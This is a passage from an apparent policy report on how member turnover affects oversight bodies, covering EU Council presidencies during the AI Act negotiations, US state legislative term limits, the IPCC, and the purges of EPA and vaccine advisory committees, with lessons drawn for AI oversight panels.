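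The speed of decisions does not settle the question either, because the treaty also gave the Parliament more power. *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, which covers laws from 2005 to 2011, found that this added power more than doubled the time the Council took in the areas affected, which would hide any modest gain or loss in speed from the new chairs.

The European Council became much more important after 2009 and took the main decisions on the euro, migration and Covid-19. A president with time to follow a crisis from one summit to the next must have helped, but national leaders would have taken charge of emergencies on that scale whoever chaired their meetings.

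The rotating presidency kept a good deal of influence. Vaznonytė (2020), in *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU*, compared presidency programmes from 1997 to 2017 and concluded that the chair still shapes much of the Council's agenda. Even in foreign policy, where the presidency no longer chairs the ministers' meetings, Poland in 2011 and Lithuania in 2013 prioritised relations with the EU's eastern neighbours during their terms.

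### The AI Act under seven presidencies

Negotiating the AI Act tested the Council's institutional memory and its ability to keep up with a fast-moving technology. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the Council adopted it 37 months later.

| Presidency | Trio | What happened to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, to June 2021 | Germany, Portugal, Slovenia | The Commission published its proposal; the Council had ten weeks to begin work |
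| Slovenia, to December 2021 | Germany, Portugal, Slovenia | First partial compromise text, which largely exempted general-purpose AI |
| France, to June 2022 | France, Czechia, Sweden | Texts on further chapters; a proposal to bring general-purpose AI under the law |
| Czechia, to December 2022 | France, Czechia, Sweden | Governments agreed the Council's position on 6 December |
| Sweden, to June 2023 | France, Czechia, Sweden | Parliament adopted its position on 14 June; first trilogue the same day |
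| Spain, to December 2023 | Spain, Belgium, Hungary | Main trilogues; political agreement on 8 December |
| Belgium, to June 2024 | Spain, Belgium, Hungary | Final legal text; the Council adopted the law on 21 May |

The clearest change at a handover concerned general-purpose AI, the part of the law that now covers frontier models. Under Slovenia's text, such systems would not automatically fall under the law. Six months later, France proposed that providers of these systems should meet some of the requirements for high-risk uses. Czechia kept the idea but left the details to a later decision by the Commission. The change of direction came at a handover between trios, but the new chair was probably only part of the reason, because the technology was also advancing and governments were learning about it.

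France had tried to bring general-purpose AI under the law, but in November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that companies developing the underlying models should mainly regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The rotating presidency did not cause this change. Spain, which held the presidency, had to find a compromise, as a permanent chair would have had to. The compromise became the law's separate rules for general-purpose models.

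Unlike the Council, the Parliament kept the same lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, from December 2021 until the end. The Council agreed on a position less than 20 months after the Commission's proposal, under four successive presidencies. The Parliament needed almost 26 months, about 18 of them under Benifei and Tudorache. It took longer partly because its committees had first argued over which of them should be in charge. The two tasks were not identical, but the comparison gives no sign that rotation slowed the Council down.

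Continuity may have helped the Parliament more in the trilogues. Its negotiators met Sweden's team once, then Spain's for the hard bargaining and Belgium's for the final text. Little was lost when Sweden handed over, because the first trilogue had taken place only about two weeks earlier. The handover from Spain was riskier because the political agreement was three weeks old, much of it still had to be put into precise legal language, and several governments were unhappy with it. Carme Artigas, the Spanish official who had led the final talks, also left her government post at the end of December. Belgium still had all 27 governments' approval by 2 February 2024. It belonged to the same presidency trio as Spain, and the General Secretariat's staff had followed the talks throughout.

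### The Digital Omnibus under Denmark and Cyprus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, moved much faster. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, when Denmark had six weeks of its presidency left, including Christmas. Denmark can have done little more than start the work, so its trio partner, Cyprus, inherited almost the whole negotiation.

Cyprus is one of the smallest EU countries and had held the presidency only once before, in 2012. By 13 March 2026 it had secured the Council's negotiating position, according to the European Commission, and by 22 June the agreed text was ready for final adoption. Governments had a strong reason to hurry, because important obligations under the AI Act were due to apply on 2 August. The omnibus was also much narrower than the AI Act. Even so, the case suggests that a small country with little recent experience of the presidency does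 not necessarily delay technical legislation.

Speed may have reduced the quality of the legislation. In a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about two deadlines in the text. The first requires the Commission to decide by 2 August 2027 where parts of the AI Act can be limited because other product laws already give enough protection. The Commission had wanted to decide this as new overlaps appeared, and feared that a deadline would turn it into a one-time exercise. The second requires it to publish guidelines a year before the rules they explain take effect in August 2028. The deadlines came out of a negotiation with the Parliament, so an inexperienced chair is not necessarily to blame.

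The same document shows that a country can still contribute after its presidency ends. Belgium, which had completed the AI Act during its presidency two years earlier, made its support for the omnibus conditional on a ban on AI systems that can generate sexually explicit content without consent. It also regretted the delay to rules on labelling AI-generated material. Belgium could set that condition because it remained a member of the Council after its presidency ended in 2024.

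When the Commission's deadlines fall due in August 2027, Greece will have held the presidency for a month. Neither Greece nor its trio partners chaired any of the talks on the omnibus. If governments then disagree about what the deadlines were for, Greece will have to ask Cyprus or the General Secretariat.

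## Did term limits weaken legislatures' oversight of government?

Unlike a country that hands over the EU Council presidency, an American state legislator who reaches a term limit has to leave the chamber, and in six states can never return to it.

State legislators oversee government by rewriting the governor's budget, ordering audits of state agencies and questioning officials about whether they are carrying out the law. Much of this work is recorded, so researchers can compare how much of it a legislature did before and after term limits took effect.

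### A natural experiment in fifty states

The states have similar systems of government but made different choices about term limits. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) counts 21 states that adopted limits in the early 1990s. The limits began to force members out in 1996 in some states and years later in others. Researchers can compare a legislature before and after its limits, then check whether legislatures without limits changed in the same way. If oversight had declined everywhere in the 1990s, term limits would be an unlikely cause.

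Six states adopted term limits and later lost them. Courts struck them down in Massachusetts, Oregon, Washington and Wyoming, and lawmakers repealed them in Idaho and Utah, according to *Impact of Term Limits Study Report* (Garty, Oban and Mitchell, 2026), which North Dakota's legislature commissioned. The courts objected to how the states had enacted the limits, which was unrelated to how well their legislatures worked. But states did not adopt limits at random. Nearly all the states that adopted them let citizens put proposals directly on the ballot, and such states may differ from the others in ways that also affect oversight.

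North Dakota adopted legislative term limits in 2022. Sixteen states now have them, covering 28% of all state legislative seats, according to Ballotpedia's *State legislative term limits*. The table shows the rules in force before the November 2026 elections.

| Kind of limit | States |
|---|---|
| 12 years in total across both chambers, for life | California, Michigan, Oklahoma |
| 8 years in each chamber, for life | Missouri, North Dakota |
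| 12 years in each chamber, for life | Nevada |
| 8 years in a row in one chamber | Arizona, Colorado, Florida, Maine, Montana, Nebraska, Ohio, South Dakota |
| 12 years in a row in one chamber | Louisiana |
| 12 years in a row across both chambers | Arkansas |

A limit on consecutive service lets members return after a break, so the legislature can get their experience back, but this seems to be rare. Nebraska requires a four-year break, and only six of its legislators have returned since the limit took effect in 2006, according to Ballotpedia's *Nebraska voters to decide on change to state legislative term limit*.

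### California's budgets, requests and audits

The most detailed evidence on oversight comes from California. Its voters passed Proposition 140 in 1990, limiting members to six years in the Assembly, the lower house, and eight in the Senate. *Adapting to Term Limits* (Cain and Kousser, 2004) measured how several of the legislature's main tools changed under the limits.

Cain and Kousser began with the budget, which the governor proposes each January and legislators can change in thousands of places before they pass it. They compared four budgets in three areas of spending, pairing years with similar politics and economic conditions. In each pair, the legislature was Democratic and the governor's party was the same in both years. For every item, they recorded the difference between the governor's proposal and the final amount, then added up the differences as a share of final spending.

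| Share of spending changed | 1980–81, before limits | 2000–01, after limits | 1987–88, before limits | 1997–98, after limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 31.8% | 8.7% | 21.2% | 3.7% |
| Higher education | 7.7% | 8.0% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Business services | 7.4% | 17.9% | 7.5% | 13.6% |
| All three | 19.5% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 6.8% |

The legislature changed about half as much of the governor's budget after term limits as before, which Cain and Kousser treat as a dramatic loss of power. But the whole decline came from health care. Legislators changed slightly more of the higher education budget than before, and about twice as much of the small budget for business services.

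Inexperience may do the most harm in health care, because legislators have to understand who qualifies for each programme and what doctors are paid. But health care may also just have had two unusual years in the 1980s, and four budgets are too few to tell.

Evidence from other states makes the overall finding more convincing. Kousser also found that legislatures in Colorado, Maine and Oregon, whose limits were then still in force, changed less of the governor's budget after limits. Legislatures in Illinois and New Mexico, which had no limits, gained power over the budget. A general shift towards stronger governors should have weakened those legislatures too.

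Cain and Kousser also counted two routine kinds of oversight. Each year the legislature attaches requests to the budget asking agencies for information, and it can order the state's auditors to investigate how agencies spend money.

| Average per year | Before Proposition 140 | 1991 to 1996 | After 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | 199 | 119 | 121 |
| Audits | 45.5 | 34.2 | 43.4 |
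| Departments audited | 33.9 | 23.8 | 26.6 |

Requests fell by 40% and had not recovered when the study ended in the early 2000s. The number of audits almost recovered, but the audits covered fewer departments than before. Before Proposition 140, the auditors finished 59% of their reports by July, in time for the new budget year. After 1996, they finished about 45% by then, although the difference could be due to chance.

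### Less experience, or less reason to try?

Term limits could weaken oversight in two ways. New members know less about the agencies they are supposed to check, and members who must soon leave have less reason to do slow, unglamorous work that may only produce results after they have gone. The difference matters when designing an AI panel, because good handover notes could help with inexperience but would not motivate members who are about to leave.

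In California, the timing makes inexperience an unlikely explanation for the decline in oversight. Requests and audits both dropped between 1991 and 1996, when many veteran legislators were still in office but knew they would have to leave. When newcomers replaced the veterans in the Assembly, requests stayed about the same and audits recovered. Cain and Kousser suggest that the veterans lost interest in oversight once they had little time left in office.

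Another possible explanation is that Proposition 140 also cut the legislature's spending on staff, mostly in its professional, nonpartisan offices. Having fewer analysts may have led to fewer requests, however motivated the legislators were. The timing therefore shows that oversight can fall before the experienced people leave, but it doesn't show exactly why.

The best test of motivation follows the same people over time. SIEPR's *State elections, policy choices, and accountability*, a policy brief from Stanford, warns that legislators may neglect their work once they can no longer run again. The research behind it covers about 6,200 legislators in 14 states with limits. It compares each person's last permitted term with their own earlier terms, using a model that amounts to

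effort = β·(final term) + the legislator's usual effort + the chamber's average that term + remainder.

Here β is the effect of being in a final term. The model accounts for each legislator's usual effort, so the result cannot come from some legislators usually working harder than others. Inexperience cannot explain it either, since legislators are at their most experienced in their final term.

Legislators' effort fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation in their final term. They missed about 12.7% of votes, compared with about 10% otherwise. They also sponsored about 6% fewer bills and did about 8% less committee work, on a scale that gives chairs more points than ordinary members. The drop was larger under lifetime limits, which leave legislators less to work for. The effect was even larger when the comparison group was legislators from New York and Texas, two states without limits.

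These declines are modest, and none of the measures captures oversight directly. Party leaders assign committee seats, so their choices may explain some of the decline in committee work. A legislator who sponsors fewer bills might be spending more time checking on agencies, though the decline in committee work makes that less likely.

Losing the chance of re-election can also free legislators from pressure to please their districts. Aidt and Shvets (2011) studied seven states and found that legislators secured less state money for their districts when they could not run again. This could be neglect or good judgement, depending on what the money was for. An expert who cannot be reappointed to an AI panel might similarly work a little less but feel freer to criticise whoever appointed them.

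Experience still mattered in California, where Cain and Kousser found that Assembly committees chaired by first-term members stopped fewer weak bills and amended fewer of the bills they received. On average, chairs and senior staff no longer stayed with a committee for more than one term. New members passed bills at about the same rate as earlier newcomers had, so they were not less capable, but they lacked the subject knowledge that takes years to build up.

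### An investigation that worked

California's legislature could still expose serious misconduct after the limits took effect. In 2000 it investigated Charles Quackenbush, the elected official who regulated the state's insurance companies. His staff had recommended more than $3 billion in fines for how insurers handled claims after the 1994 Northridge earthquake. Only one company paid a fine, of $100,000. Three insurers gave $11 million to a foundation, which spent $3 million on public service announcements starring Quackenbush. He resigned that July.

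The legislature had outside help in discovering the problem. A resident phoned the Senate's insurance committee to ask who was paying for the announcements, and a Los Angeles Times reporter uncovered much of the rest. Several legislators who led the investigation had long experience in the state capital. Jackie Speier, who chaired the Senate committee, had spent ten years in the Assembly. The Assembly also hired a lawyer who had investigated white-collar crime, because none of the members had handled anything similar.

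Robert Hertzberg, the Assembly's speaker, had made oversight a priority and created an office for it. After his term limit forced him out in 2002, the office "got lost in the shuffle of new Speakers", one interviewee told Cain. The legislature had learned how to run a difficult investigation, then let the office that could have preserved that knowledge disappear. An AI overseer that hires specialists for one urgent case could easily lose what it learned in the same way.

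### Governors and agencies gain

Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002, when term limits had taken effect in 11 of them. They found that limits gave governors and state agencies more influence, and party leaders and committee chairs less. Limits made almost no difference to the types of people elected, so that is unlikely to explain the shift.

The survey measures legislators' opinions about who had influence, and members who resented the limits may have exaggerated the damage. But Cain and Kousser's budget records support the survey's findings. An earlier survey of nearly 3,000 legislators by Carey, Niemi and Powell also found power moving towards governors in the 1990s, when the limits were just starting to take effect. Their book, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, also concludes that limits changed legislatures much less than supporters had predicted.

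Agencies gain from term limits partly because their officials stay. The chair of a California Senate committee said in a 2002 interview, quoted by Cain and Kousser, "The bureaucracies know that they can wait us out." She said agencies stalled or ignored legislators' instructions because they expected those legislators to leave. The EU's AI Office has a similar advantage over the AI Board's chairs, who serve for six months, although there is no evidence that the office has used it this way.

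Legislators' hopes for their next jobs may also weaken oversight. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits*, many want senior posts in state government when their terms end, which puts them at a further disadvantage in dealing with the executive.

It is less clear whether legislative staff gain influence. Carey, Niemi and Powell thought they possibly did, and staff are the obvious people to ask for help when every member is new. In California, though, new legislators brought in new staff, and members who moved from the Assembly to the Senate took their experienced staff with them. Staff can make up for members' lost experience only if they stay longer than the members do, which is an argument for a permanent secretariat.

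When term limits forced experienced legislators out of one chamber, some moved to the other. *Time, Term Limits, and Turnover* (Moncrief, Niemi and Powell 2004) found a strong link between term limits and movement between chambers. In California, nearly every senator had already served in the Assembly, and the Senate increasingly rewrote the Assembly's work. The number of times it replaced a bill's contents nearly doubled between 1993–94 and 1997–98. The legislature as a whole kept more experience than the Assembly's turnover would suggest. Members leaving an AI panel usually have no upper house to move to.

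### Do lobbyists gain too?

Opponents of term limits often argue that inexperienced legislators will depend on lobbyists, who know the subject and remember the last time it came up. Supporters argue the opposite, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says a seat is worth less to lobbyists when its holder will soon leave. It points to lobbyists in Maine, Michigan and Ohio who disliked having to build new relationships.

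Both arguments are plausible, because a lobbyist can lose longtime allies in the legislature and still know more than the new members. According to Cain and Kousser, California legislators who staffed their offices mostly with novices relied heavily on lobbyists for expertise, but members soon learned to hire some experienced staff. The political scientist Mary Kroeger found in 2017 that interest groups had a lot of influence on state legislation, especially through term-limited legislators. Garty and colleagues conclude from earlier research that lobbyists tend to keep their influence under term limits and sometimes gain more.

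Campaign donations do not settle whether term limits weakened oversight. Cain and Kousser found that party leaders, committee chairs and ordinary members each received about the same share of donations in 1996 as in 1986. This suggests donors had not changed their minds about who mattered in the legislature, but it doesn't show how much they got in return.

The evidence that lobbyists gain from term limits is therefore weaker than the evidence that governors and agencies do. This is less reassuring for AI, because a frontier AI company has the advantages of both lobbyists and agencies. Like a state agency, it holds information that overseers need and can wait for them to leave, and it can also offer to help them understand a difficult subject, as a lobbyist does.

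### Longer limits, training and more staff

The most common fix lets legislators spend all their permitted time in one chamber. Cain and Kousser recommended a total of 14 years, served in either chamber or both. In 2012 California's voters approved a stricter version, which cut the total from 14 years to 12 but doubled the maximum in the Assembly from 6 to 12. If every member served the maximum and departures were evenly spread, an Assembly member's average experience would rise from 3 years to 6.

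Michigan, which had also limited members to six years in its lower house and eight in its upper house, made a similar change in 2022. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* had recommended the approach to give members more time to learn their committees' subjects and to smooth out waves of departures, such as the large one expected in 2019. The UN's AI panel faces a similar wave in 2029.

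No study seems to have repeated Cain and Kousser's counts of audits, requests and budget changes for the years since 2012. Such a study would be valuable because California changed how long members could stay without restoring the legislature it had before 1990. If oversight recovered as the Assembly became more experienced, that would be much better evidence about the effect of experience than the original comparison.

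Voters have been reluctant to relax term limits. Californians rejected an earlier change in February 2008 (Center for Governmental Studies, *Citizen Legislators or Political Musical Chairs?*). In 2012, 65% of Nebraska voters opposed allowing a third consecutive term. Nebraska's legislature put the same extension on the November 2026 ballot (CSG Midwest, *Capital Closeup*, 2025). North Dakota's legislators also proposed a change, but the state's Supreme Court found it unconstitutional and took it off the ballot (Dalrymple, *North Dakota Supreme Court tosses ballot measure, finding term limits proposal unconstitutional*, 2026).

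Training is easier to introduce, but the only measured results are disappointing. California's Assembly set up an institute to teach new members and staff how the legislature works. Cain and Kousser compared members elected in 1996, before the training existed, with members elected in 1998, who received it. The share of Democrats' bills that became law rose from 43% to 46%, while the Republican share fell from 35% to 31%. Both changes may be due to a Democratic governor replacing a Republican one between the two periods. The training also made no clear difference to the number of bills that passed the legislature.

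Passing bills is also a poor measure of whether someone has learned to oversee an agency. Cain and Kousser found that the training was clearly weak on oversight and recommended more oversight training for staff. Most legislators attended only the first training sessions and preferred to learn from experienced colleagues, which becomes harder as more of those colleagues leave.

North Dakota is preparing for its term limits, which will affect an estimated 34% of current legislators in 2028 and 51% in 2030. In 2025 the legislature approved a plan to add 25 staff in each of two successive two-year budgets. Garty and colleagues also recommend formal mentoring and a library of training material that members can use at any time.

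North Dakota could become a useful test because it is adding staff before term limits force members out. California cut its staff when it adopted limits, so researchers have struggled to separate the two effects. If North Dakota's oversight holds up after 2030, that will suggest that staff can make up for much of the experience lost when members leave. If oversight weakens, the loss of experienced legislators will look more important than the California evidence implies.

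### Why an AI panel may be different

Legislators are generalists. Voters do not choose them for their knowledge of insurance or health care, so legislators must learn these subjects while dealing with dozens of others. An AI panel should therefore lose less technical expertise when its experts are replaced than a legislature does when a committee chair is replaced, but at least as much procedural knowledge and institutional memory.

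Terms on AI panels are also much shorter. Members of California's Assembly could serve six years under the original limit, while the EU's scientific panel has two-year terms and the UN's has three-year terms. A legislator in their final two-year term had often already spent several years in the chamber, whereas an EU expert who does not expect renewal is in their final term from the start.

The last-term effect may be weaker for experts, because they have no voters to impress and care instead about their reputation among other researchers, which will outlast their time on the panel. But much of a panel's work is confidential, so outsiders may never learn which members read a company's safety report carefully. Nobody has measured whether experts on AI panels work less as their terms run out.

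California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. Of the three, only California limits its legislators' terms, though Illinois has experimented with limits for legislative leaders, according to Huhn's *Term Limits for Leaders*. Three states are too few to show whether term limits affect how a legislature handles AI. The laws are also very new, and experience is likely to matter more in a few years, when legislators have to check whether state officials are enforcing them.

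## What happens to scientific advice when a panel's members are replaced?

Voters choose the successors of term-limited legislators, but the official who receives a scientific panel's advice often chooses its new members. If the advice gets worse after members are replaced, the panel may have lost knowledge when they left, or the official may have chosen the wrong successors or changed the staff and procedures the panel relied on. Staggered terms and good handover notes help only with the loss of knowledge.

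### The climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) replaces most of its people in every assessment cycle, which now lasts six to eight years. At the start of a cycle, member governments elect a bureau of 34 scientists, including the IPCC chair and two co-chairs for each of three working groups. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the bureau selects them for a single report. The authors work unpaid.

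More than half of the IPCC's authors are usually new. The IPCC chose 721 authors for its sixth assessment in 2018, and 53% had never taken part before. In the fifth assessment, newcomers made up over 60%. But the IPCC's procedures call for a mix of people with and without earlier experience of its work, so a chapter team will probably include someone who remembers how the last report handled a dispute. The EU's rules for choosing a new AI panel don't call for such a mix.

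Leaders often change jobs within the IPCC instead of leaving it. Jim Skea, the chair since 2023, co-chaired the working group on cutting emissions during the previous assessment cycle. His predecessor, Hoesung Lee, had been a vice-chair.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after embarrassing errors in its 2007 report. The council recommended limiting the chair and the working groups' co-chairs to one assessment each, so that every assessment would have a fresh approach and a variety of perspectives. At the time a chair could serve two six-year terms, which the council considered too long for such a fast-moving and contested field. Rajendra Pachauri, then the chair, stayed for a second assessment, but his elected successor, Hoesung Lee, left after one.

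The best-known error was the 2007 report's statement that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but its authors did not deal with their comments properly. Long service had not caused this error, and the remedy was to enforce the review process more strictly, which a panel can do however long its members serve.

Memory is most at risk in the technical support units, the small paid staffs that organise each working group's meetings, track its drafts and manage the review. In the review of the sixth assessment's first volume, authors had to respond to more than 78,000 comments. A co-chair's government usually hosts and pays for the unit, so the unit tends to move when the co-chairs change. The unit for the group on cutting emissions was in Potsdam for the fifth assessment, London for the sixth and the United States for the seventh.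 After each move, a mostly new staff has to learn the job from files and calls to their predecessors.

Nobody seems to have measured how much knowledge the IPCC loses between cycles, but the loss evidently hasn't stopped it from producing reports. Losing a support unit in the middle of a cycle is probably worse. In February 2025 NASA cancelled the contract for the American unit, which left one working group without its support staff, although the scientists whom governments had elected were still in office. The US government also kept the group's co-chair, the NASA scientist Katherine Calvin, from attending a planning meeting in China.

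The IPCC can tolerate so much turnover because most of its memory is public. It summarises published research and releases the review comments and the authors' answers. It also uses fixed terms for uncertainty, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% from one report to the next. An AI panel that works from confidential company data can pass on much less to new members through public records.

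### New rules for the EPA's advisers

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone who held an EPA grant from sitting on the agency's advisory committees. In the same policy, he told the agency to rotate members regularly to bring in fresh perspectives.

*EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared roughly the first 15 months of the Trump administration with the same period under Barack Obama. It found large changes on four of the 18 committees it examined.

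| Committee | What GAO measured | January 2009 to March 2010 | January 2017 to March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board | Share of academics | 83% to 82% | 77% to 50% |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | Share of academics | 55% to 56% | 65% to 20% |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | Members who left | 18% | 71% |
| Clean Air Act Advisory Committee | Members who left | 3% | 62% |
| Pesticide Program Dialogue Committee | Members who left | 0% | 63% |

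Some of this turnover would have happened anyway. Twelve of the 17 scientific counselors left. According to the EPA, one of them resigned and five had reached the six-year limit, but six of the other 11 members also left.

The EPA told GAO that it had deliberately cut the number of academics on the Science Advisory Board because 77% was too large a share for one group. Courthouse News reported that Ralph Norman, a Republican congressman, made a similar point at a hearing in July 2019, when he questioned the balance of a board that had been 80% academics. Pruitt argued that people who depended on the agency's grants could not advise it independently, and said that members of three committees had received about $77 million from the EPA over three years.

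The worry is reasonable, since a scientist might hesitate to criticise an agency that pays for their laboratory. But the EPA gives grants to researchers who are good at studying pollution, so the rule excluded many of the people who knew the subject best. It also exempted state, tribal and local governments that received EPA money, and it did not exclude people who worked for companies the EPA regulates. Academics are not a single interest group the way oil refiners are, although they may share assumptions about what counts as good evidence.

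The EPA's appointment procedures weakened at the same time. Staff were supposed to write down why they recommended each candidate, but GAO found no written reasons in the files for 20 people appointed in fiscal year 2018 to the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The EPA replied that staff had briefed its managers in person, which it considered better. According to Inside Climate News' *Trump's EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds*, a senior official called the finding "inaccurate and possibly misleading" and asked GAO to remove it. GAO kept the finding in its report. A good briefing can lead to a good appointment, but it leaves the next administration with no record of what expertise the committee was meant to have.

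The EPA was also careless about checking for conflicts of interest, which it had cited to justify its new policy. Of the 74 financial disclosure forms that GAO reviewed, 17 lacked an ethics official's signature confirming compliance. At times in 2017 the ethics office had fewer than three full-time staff. Federal ethics inspectors had found similar gaps in forms from 2015, before the policy existed.

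### What the particle panel knew

The EPA's review of its limits on fine particles shows what the loss of expertise changed. Fine particles are specks of soot and other pollutants small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advises the EPA on these limits, but its seven members cover six common pollutants, so for decades it had worked with a larger panel of specialists on each review.

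In October 2018 the EPA disbanded the particle panel and dropped plans for a similar one on ozone. The following April the seven remaining advisers told the agency they lacked the expertise for the job, and asked it to bring back the old panel or appoint one like it. The EPA instead gave them a list of twelve consultants they could question in writing. Consultants can supply missing facts this way, but they can't interrupt when the committee misreads a study.

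The choice of members mattered as well as the lack of specialists. The committee's chair, Tony Cox, was a risk consultant who had received research funding from the American Petroleum Institute. The EPA usually judges whether pollution causes disease by combining several kinds of imperfect evidence. Cox rejected this method and wanted stricter proof. More specialists might have argued with him, but his position did not come from inexperience.

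The dismissed scientists met without the EPA in October 2019. They concluded that the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air was too high and recommended 8 to 10. The official committee could not agree whether to lower it. In December 2020 the EPA kept the limit at 12.

The best available test of whether replacing everyone at once ruins scientific advice began in March 2021, when Joe Biden's new EPA administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of both the clean air committee and the Science Advisory Board. He appointed seven new clean air advisers in June, led by the biostatistician Lianne Sheppard, and restored the specialist panel. By March 2022 all seven agreed that the limit was too high, and most favoured 8 to 10. The EPA set it at 9 in February 2024 and estimated that this would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032.

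The clean air committee delivered expert advice within a year of losing all its members. It could do so partly because Sheppard had served on the panel that the EPA disbanded in 2018 and brought that memory to the new committee. The comparison is imperfect because the new committee also had newer studies.

Sheppard and her colleagues had reached their view of the particle limit by reviewing the evidence in detail, with specialists in every relevant field, which the committee of 2019 had said it was unable to do. Sheppard's view was already known when Regan chose her, so a sceptic could object that he, like Pruitt, picked people whose conclusions he could predict. Cox and another former adviser made a version of this argument in court, complaining that the new committee had no members linked to industry, and lost.

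Dismissing every member at once also became easier to repeat. In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed both committees again. An adviser's official term now offers little protection if the presidency changes hands, and scientists may be less willing to spend months on a review they don't expect to finish.

### Seventeen vaccine advisers

Since 1964, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the US government on who should receive which vaccines. Its recommendations to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also help determine which vaccines insurers must cover. Members served overlapping terms of up to four years until 9 June 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17. He named the first replacements two days later. The federal judge Brian Murphy wrote in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary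 Injunction* (2026) that choosing members had previously taken about two years.

Kennedy argued that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it approved every vaccine it reviewed. His department added that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024. Without the removals, the department said, Donald Trump could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

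The department was describing the purpose of staggered terms, which is to stop a new government from taking over a panel in its first few months. They failed here because the secretary was able and willing to dismiss members before their terms ended. A rule that members can be dismissed only for cause, like the one for the EU's AI panel, offers better protection than any schedule of terms.

The evidence for widespread conflicts of interest was weak by 2025. Genevieve Kanter of the University of Southern California and colleagues found that the share of committee members reporting a conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The committee also had not always backed vaccines. In 1999 it withdrew its recommendation of a rotavirus vaccine that could cause bowel obstruction, and in 2016 it advised against a nasal flu spray that had stopped working well.

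The argument about shared blind spots is harder to dismiss, because vaccine specialists have often spent their careers promoting vaccination and could be slow to notice a harm they do not expect. In March's simulation, organisations stop learning once everyone agrees, which gives some reason to add outsiders. It gives much less reason to replace every specialist, or to choose newcomers who already agree with the person appointing them.

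### Working groups, evidence and votes

The committee had relied on working groups, which included doctors' associations and other outside organisations, to study the research and draft proposals before its members voted. Around the start of August 2025, the department excluded these organisations from the working groups, calling them special interest groups. The new members therefore lost many of the people who could have explained earlier decisions.

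The committee also had a standard method for turning evidence into a recommendation. Members compared a vaccine's benefits and harms, then considered factors such as cost, fairness and whether patients would accept it. In June 2025 the new members voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative, without the usual working-group review. Lyn Redwood, a former leader of the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy used to run, gave the main presentation.

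Some of the later trouble seemed to come from inexperience. In September 2025 the committee recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). Members also voted to keep paying for the combined vaccine through a federal programme for children, then reversed that vote the next day after some of them said they had not understood it. When the hepatitis B vote came up in December, one member complained that he had seen three versions of the question in 72 hours. Any committee of newcomers might make mistakes like these, and a few experienced members could have prevented most of them.

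Inexperience alone does not explain how the members voted. They voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn and to leave the choice to parents when the mother tests negative. The three who voted no included Cody Meissner, a paediatrician who had served on the committee years earlier, and Joseph Hibbeln, a psychiatrist whom Murphy later listed among the members without relevant expertise.

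The government bypassed the committee before and after replacing its members. In May 2025, without consulting the 17 members then serving, Kennedy ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. In January 2026, after Kennedy had chosen the new members himself, the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, again without a recommendation from the committee. Better members or a longer handover would not have prevented either decision.

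### What the court objected to

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January changes, the committee's disputed votes and the appointments of 13 members. He objected to whom Kennedy had chosen and how, but he did not rule that a secretary may never replace a whole committee.

US law requires an advisory committee to be fairly balanced in its points of view and suited to its task. The government argued that the new members all had advanced degrees and had a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, but found that only six of the 15 then serving had any meaningful experience with vaccines. That count was generous, because he assumed, without examining their qualifications, that the two newest members were qualified.

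When Murphy reviewed individual members, he separated general ability from relevant, current knowledge. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management, had published two papers on vaccines, both only months before his appointment. Robert Malone had worked on the technology behind some Covid-19 vaccines, but his only work in the court record dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and Murphy doubted that this was expertise in today's vaccines. A strict appointing authority could have the same doubt about an AI expert whose last hands-on work was three years ago.

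Murphy also criticised the selection process. The committee's own membership plan called for wide outreach, written applications and a detailed review by a steering committee. Kennedy named the first new members less than four months after taking office, and the department did not explain why it departed from the plan. Murphy treated the unexplained departure as strong evidence of a legal problem in itself. A 2020 decision by the appeals court for his region helped him do so, because it had found, in a dispute over the EPA's grant policy, that judges could enforce the balance rule.

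The ruling left the committee unable to work. "How can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?" Murphy asked (BioWorld, *Judge pauses Kennedy’s changes to ACIP, vaccine schedules*). The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, the chief appeals judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed or justified that block (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The government said it feared that the courts would block any new appointees too. By the time of the hearing, the committee had cancelled two meetings.

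### An empty committee

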